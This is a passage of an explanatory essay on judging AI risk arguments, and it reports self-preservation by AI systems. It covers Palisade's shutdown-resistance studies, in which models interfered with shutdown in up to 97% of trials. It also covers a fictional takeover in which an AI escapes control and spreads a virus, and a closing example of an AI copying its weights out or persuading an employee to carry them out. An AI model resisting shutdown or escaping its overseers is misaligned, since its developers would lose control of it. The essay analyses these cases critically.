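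Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions caused the interference. The models were told to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the researchers specified that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the interference stopped. They concluded that the models had been trying to complete an ambiguous task, not to preserve themselves.

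Palisade replied with *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, a much larger study by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish that covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Even when explicitly told not to, some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials. The rates depended on how clearly and strongly Palisade worded the instruction, and on whether the prompt evoked self-preservation. Surprisingly, models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions that they usually intend to outrank the user's.

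Both groups may be right about their own runs. Ambiguity seems to explain the behaviour that Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined, but it can't easily explain a model that disobeys a clear instruction in nearly every trial.

Their explanation doesn't conflict with the argument for instrumental convergence either. That argument requires only that a machine have a goal that a shutdown would get in the way of, not that it want to survive. A model that interferes with its shutdown to finish some maths problems is doing roughly what the argument predicts. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's clarification is still important because it shows that in some models one sentence can remove the tendency to interfere.

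### What the shutdown tests have to do with the theorems

Palisade's percentages are easy to confuse with the shares in the power-seeking theorems. The robot at the fork does best to avoid shutdown under 18 of the 24 permutations of its rewards, which is a share of possible goals. Palisade's figure of seven runs out of 100 measures how often one trained model, o3, behaved a certain way under one set of instructions. Running o3 another thousand times would give a better estimate of its behaviour, but it wouldn't sample any other goals.

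Most of the hypotheses are also in doubt. The theorem about optimal policies applies only to an agent that maximises its reward function, and nobody knows whether a language model has a reward function in that sense. It also assumes that shutdown and continued operation lead to separate sets of lasting outcomes, but in Palisade's test a shutdown ends one session while other copies of the model keep running elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar's version for trained agents assumes a situation from which the agent can't return to anything it saw in training, and a few maths problems on a computer don't really meet that condition. The later theorem about retargetable decision-makers fits a little better, since changing the instructions does change what these models choose, but someone would still have to vary the goals systematically.

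Researchers could describe the fork to a model, assign 1, 2, 3 and 4 points to the off state and the three rooms, and try all 24 orders. A model that always sought the most points would avoid shutdown in 18 of them. The other six orders, in which the off state is worth the most, would be the most informative. If the model avoided shutdown in 22 orders, it would have given up points to stay on in at least four of those six, so its goal would have to include something besides points.

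The off-switch game has different assumptions, and Palisade's notice violates an important one. In the game, the robot waits because it can learn from its owner's decision whether its action is good or bad. Palisade's shutdown came after a set number of problems, whatever the next problem was, so a robot that cared only about its owner's interests would learn nothing from it. The written instruction, however, states directly what the user wants. A model that defies a clear instruction has either misread it or is pursuing something other than the user's wishes, and in neither case does the theorem guarantee that it will defer.

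### The same payoffs with a different story

An experimenter can change the story of a game while keeping its formal structure the same. Psychologists did this with people long before anyone tried it with language models. In a 2004 study, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play the same Prisoner's Dilemma under two names. About two thirds cooperated when it was called the "Community Game", and about one third when it was called the "Wall Street Game".

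Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari published a larger version in 2024, using the language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. They used four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, and presented each through five different stories. In one story two heads of state meet at a summit, and in another two friends try to reach a compromise. Each model played each of the 20 combinations 300 times. GPT-3.5 was very sensitive to the story and poor at abstract strategy. GPT-4's choices depended more on the payoffs, but it distinguished only roughly between the games. LLaMa-2 made finer distinctions between the games, and the story also affected its choices. All three models are now several generations old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

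In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, but only if the payoffs include everything the player cares about. A model that cooperates with a friend and defects against a rival firm therefore doesn't necessarily violate game theory. Suppose that two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose also that a player values each of a friend's points at w of its own. If the friend cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 4. If the friend defects, cooperating is worth 4w and defecting is worth 1 + w. In both cases, cooperating is better when w is more than a third. A player who cares that much about a friend is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the theorem about defecting doesn't apply.

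The model might also be ignoring the numbers and simply continuing a story about friends in the usual way. Changing one payoff would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the player values the friend's points at half its own and expects the friend to cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 4.5, so the player should cooperate when the payoff for defecting alone is 4 and defect when it is 10. A model that cooperates in both cases may be giving the friend's points more than half weight, but if it still cooperates when the payoff is 10,000, it probably isn't weighing the payoffs at all.

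## When a detailed story misleads

If a model cooperates with a friend whatever the payoffs are, its choice depends on the story and not on them. People do this too, even when they know the arithmetic.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, has a philosophy degree, and as a student cared deeply about social justice. The students had to pick the more probable of two statements: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. Most of them (85%) picked the second, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and an 80% chance that she is an active feminist if so, the chance of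 both is 4%.

Because students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman reworded the statement so that it clearly included feminist bank tellers as well as others. In a new group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When students could win $10 by betting on one of the original statements, 56% made the worse bet. Even among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error.

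Professional forecasters did no better. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman split 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few high answers) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding a possible cause more than tripled the average estimate, even though the combined forecast excluded any suspension without an invasion of Poland.

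Each forecaster saw only one version. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay that applies the result to futurists, points out that the first group therefore can't have taken the question to mean a suspension without an invasion.

The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. A forecaster who had forgotten about Poland might have given 0.14%, then read about an invasion and reasonably decided that a suspension was more likely than that. Similarly, students put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people in North America at 2.2%, and the chance of such a flood following a Californian earthquake at 3.1%. The earthquake may have reminded them of a cause they had overlooked. A story can improve an estimate if the reader raises the estimate for floods in general and keeps the one for earthquake floods below it.

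### Long chains and many routes

Tversky and Kahneman also warned that when people judge probability by telling stories, they favour an outcome at the end of a chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways.

Suppose a story has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step believable may feel that the ending is more likely than not, even though there is about a 67% chance that it won't happen as described.

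Suppose a hospital's backup generator could fail during a power cut in ten independent ways, such as a flat battery or stale fuel, each with a 3% chance. A story about any one of these failures is unconvincing, because that failure is very unlikely. But the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. An engineer who proves that the battery is fine refutes one story but only lowers the chance of failure to 24%.

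The calculation changes if the routes aren't independent. Suppose all ten faults can occur only if the hospital skipped the generator's last service. If there is a 30% chance that it did, and each fault then has an independent 10% chance, each still has a 3% chance overall. The chance of at least one fault is now about 20%, and a signed service record would reduce it to zero. Someone who wants to refute a general claim should therefore look for a premise that all the routes share, since disproving a detail of one route lowers the overall chance much less.

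### The same puzzle in different words

Stories also affect how well people reason about problems with the same structure. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, and usually only about one in ten answers correctly.

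In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a version set in a bar, where each card stands for a customer and has a drink on one side and an age on the other. The visible sides show beer, Coke, 22 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Nearly three quarters of the students correctly chose the cards showing beer and 16. None of the students solved the version with letters and numbers.

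Beer matches A, Coke matches K, 22 matches 4 and 16 matches 7. Corresponding combinations break the rule in both versions, so the answer is the same. But the checks have different purposes. An odd number behind the A would make the card rule false, whereas a 16-year-old with a beer breaks the drinking rule without making it false. Psychologists disagree about whether people do better on the bar version because of this difference, because they are familiar with bars or because they have a special talent for catching cheats. Someone who solves the bar version may still turn over the 4 in the letter version, so agreeing with a story is poor evidence of understanding the theorem behind it.

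Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon studied versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks of different sizes between three pegs. They may move only the top disk on a peg, and never onto a smaller disk. In another version, three monsters pass globes to each other. A monster with several globes may pass on only the largest, and never to a monster that has a larger one. The monsters match the pegs, and the globes match the disks in reverse order of size. A third version, in which the monsters keep their globes but change the globes' sizes, took people about twice as long as the passing version. In experiments published in 1985, the hardest version took up to 16 times as long as the version with disks and pegs, which was the easiest.

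Much of the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of the rules. With real disks, people can see at a glance which ones are free to move, but they have to memorise the rules about monsters. Other researchers later found a much smaller gap between the easy and hard versions when people worked on the puzzle on a computer, rather than with pencil and paper while thinking aloud.

An argument can seem stronger or weaker when it is reworded, even if its logic hasn't changed. Savage, for example, changed his choice between Allais's gambles after redrawing them as a lottery. A reader who is convinced by a story about a deceptive AI could retell it with a dishonest accountant in the AI's place and see whether any step now looks doubtful. If one does, the reader can then ask whether AIs and accountants really differ at that step.

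### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, combines a detailed story with a quantitative forecast. In the story, AI companies automate programming and then AI research, and they reach superintelligence before the end of 2027. In one ending the race continues and leads to catastrophe, and in a second, more hopeful ending people slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to avoid vague claims, and said that being concrete meant describing only one of many possible futures.

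*AI 2027* is set in 2027 because its authors thought that was the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Someone might, for example, give 2027 a probability of 18%, 2028 14%, 2029 11% and 2030 8%, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. When they later published new forecasts, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new medians and reported a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected this, and its authors admitted that they hadn't displayed the old medians or the new most likely year very prominently.

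The whole story is less likely than superintelligence arriving in 2027, because that could happen even if many of the story's other details turned out differently.

The forecast came with a computer model of when AI would outperform human programmers. One version extrapolated time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks an AI can complete, in terms of how long a skilled person would need. The authors gave about 40% of the weight to a curve on which the time horizon doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A critic who writes as titotal examined the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and found that this curve always reaches infinity at the same time. The doublings take

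4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months,

however many there are. The model started from a time horizon of 15 minutes. If it had started from 15 nanoseconds, the curve would have needed about 44 months to reach 15 minutes and only one more to reach infinity.

titotal accepted that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period, but found little justification for choosing it. The authors had also treated the 10% as certain. At 5%, the curve would take 90 months to reach infinity instead of 45. And the data could hardly distinguish between very different futures. titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well, and for 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

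The authors had also shared a graph that looked like the model's forecast but hadn't come from the model. After titotal questioned it, Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared it with simulations and agreed that it wasn't representative.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* thanks titotal for finding a few mistakes but disagrees with most of the criticisms. It argues that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone, and compares the project to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can't predict a war precisely but can leave people better prepared. That is a good reason to publish a rough model, but it doesn't justify any extra confidence readers may have gained from seeing a story next to a graph, which titotal thought might explain why the project spread so widely.

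The criticism showed that the model was weak support for the date, but the date could still have been about right. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantitative measures were progressing at about 65% of the story's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a model run that matched the story, but only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph. Anyone who judged the forecast by the graph would therefore have thought it was doing much worse than it was.

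By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the overall pace at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. An outside comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. Its revenue forecast was even too low. It predicted $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

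The authors' own forecasts also moved earlier. They define an "automated coder" as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030.

In November, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the story. In their most aggressive forecast in August, the chance of this happening so soon was less than 4%. They all now expect AI to replace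 human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

Eleven days later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argued that such forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam calculated that, at an 80% success rate, AI 2027 implies a time horizon more than 100 times as long as the one for real research tasks. Naam also complained that Anthropic had made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report, so outsiders can't check it.

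Both sides could be right, because they measure different things. A laboratory could speed up its research by giving AI thousands of half-hour tasks, even if the AI couldn't complete a month-long project alone. But AI 2027 predicts both faster research and AI systems that work alone for long periods, so getting one prediction right doesn't make up for getting the other wrong.

We can also infer little about the story's endings from its record. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed Kokotajlo's earlier story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and found that its technical forecasts had held up while its political and cultural ones mostly hadn't. If the same is true of AI 2027, its accuracy about revenue and coding is weak evidence that governments will respond as the story describes, and even weaker evidence about what a superintelligent AI would want.

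### Losing to a stronger player

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell one story of an AI takeover. A company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which secretly escapes the company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and releases a virus that causes cancers. The survivors come to depend on AI for treatment and labour, and humanity eventually dies out. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to unfold this way, and they say nobody can foresee how they actually will.

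They defend the general claim with a comparison to chess. You can be confident of losing to a much stronger player without knowing what moves they will make. If you could predict their moves, you would be as good a player yourself. On this argument, showing that Sable's virus wouldn't work doesn't refute the general claim, because a real superintelligence might do something else.

The claim about chess is correct, and the rating system puts numbers on it. If a player is rated D points below the opponent, the player's expected score per game is

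1/(1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. At 400 points below, that is about 9%, and at 800 points below, about 1%. The formula doesn't mention moves at all.

But the ratings summarise the results of many earlier games, and nobody has a record of contests between humanity and superintelligent machines. A chess opponent is also trying to beat you, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument that an AI's goals would conflict with ours. And skill can decide a game of chess, but in noughts and crosses a careful eight-year-old can draw every game against the best computer in the world. The comparison works only if taking over the world is more like chess than like noughts and crosses, even though people start with nearly all the pieces. The world offers more room for clever moves than a grid of nine squares, but Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that it offers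 enough.

Another objection is that nobody can test a claim if its defenders keep it even after every story supporting it fails. If a critic shows that the virus wouldn't work and then that the AI couldn't hide its spending, a defender can always answer that a real superintelligence would find another way.

How much a failed story should count depends on how good people are at thinking of routes that would work. Suppose a critic gives a 50% chance that a takeover is possible and examines five proposed routes. Each route has a 50% chance of surviving scrutiny if a takeover is possible, and a 5% chance of surviving by mistake if it isn't. If all five fail, and the results are independent, the critic should lower the estimate to 4%. But if people are so bad at guessing a superior opponent's methods that each route would survive only 10% of the time even when a takeover is possible, five failures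 should lower the estimate only to 43%.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably argue that the 10% figure is closer to the truth, but it also weakens the evidence from a story that succeeds. If one route survives scrutiny, the probability of the claim rises from 50% to 91% with the higher figure, but only to 67% with the 10% figure. A defender therefore can't treat Sable's success as strong evidence for the claim while dismissing Sable's failures as irrelevant.

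Researchers can partly test the claim by testing some of its premises separately. For instance, the replays of Mythos 5's attack provide evidence about whether a trained model will pursue a task even when it says that doing so would harm people. The premise that a much more capable system would defeat everyone who tried to stop it is harder to test safely.

### What a story exposes

These problems are reasons to be careful when judging how probable a story is, but stories have other uses. Tversky and Kahneman thought stories could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade their predictions in AI 2027 because those predictions were concrete and falsifiable. If they had written only that AI would soon transform the economy, nobody could have calculated whether progress was running at 65% or 90% of the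 predicted pace. Similarly, titotal could find the problem with the 45 months because the code was public.

Writing a story also forces its author to explain how one step leads to the next, which is why Christiano asks for more detail wherever a failure story seems doubtful. One story might say only that "the AI escapes." In a more specific version, the AI might copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, to a rented server over a weekend. A security engineer can check whether that is possible. If the weights take up two terabytes and the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the copy will take about eighteen and a half days, much longer than a weekend.

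The storyteller might reply that the AI could compress the weights, or persuade an employee to carry them out on a drive. The engineer can then estimate how far the weights would compress and ask who is allowed to bring a drive into the building. This exchange is useful even if neither of them believes the escape is likely, and the company may end up with a new traffic limit.
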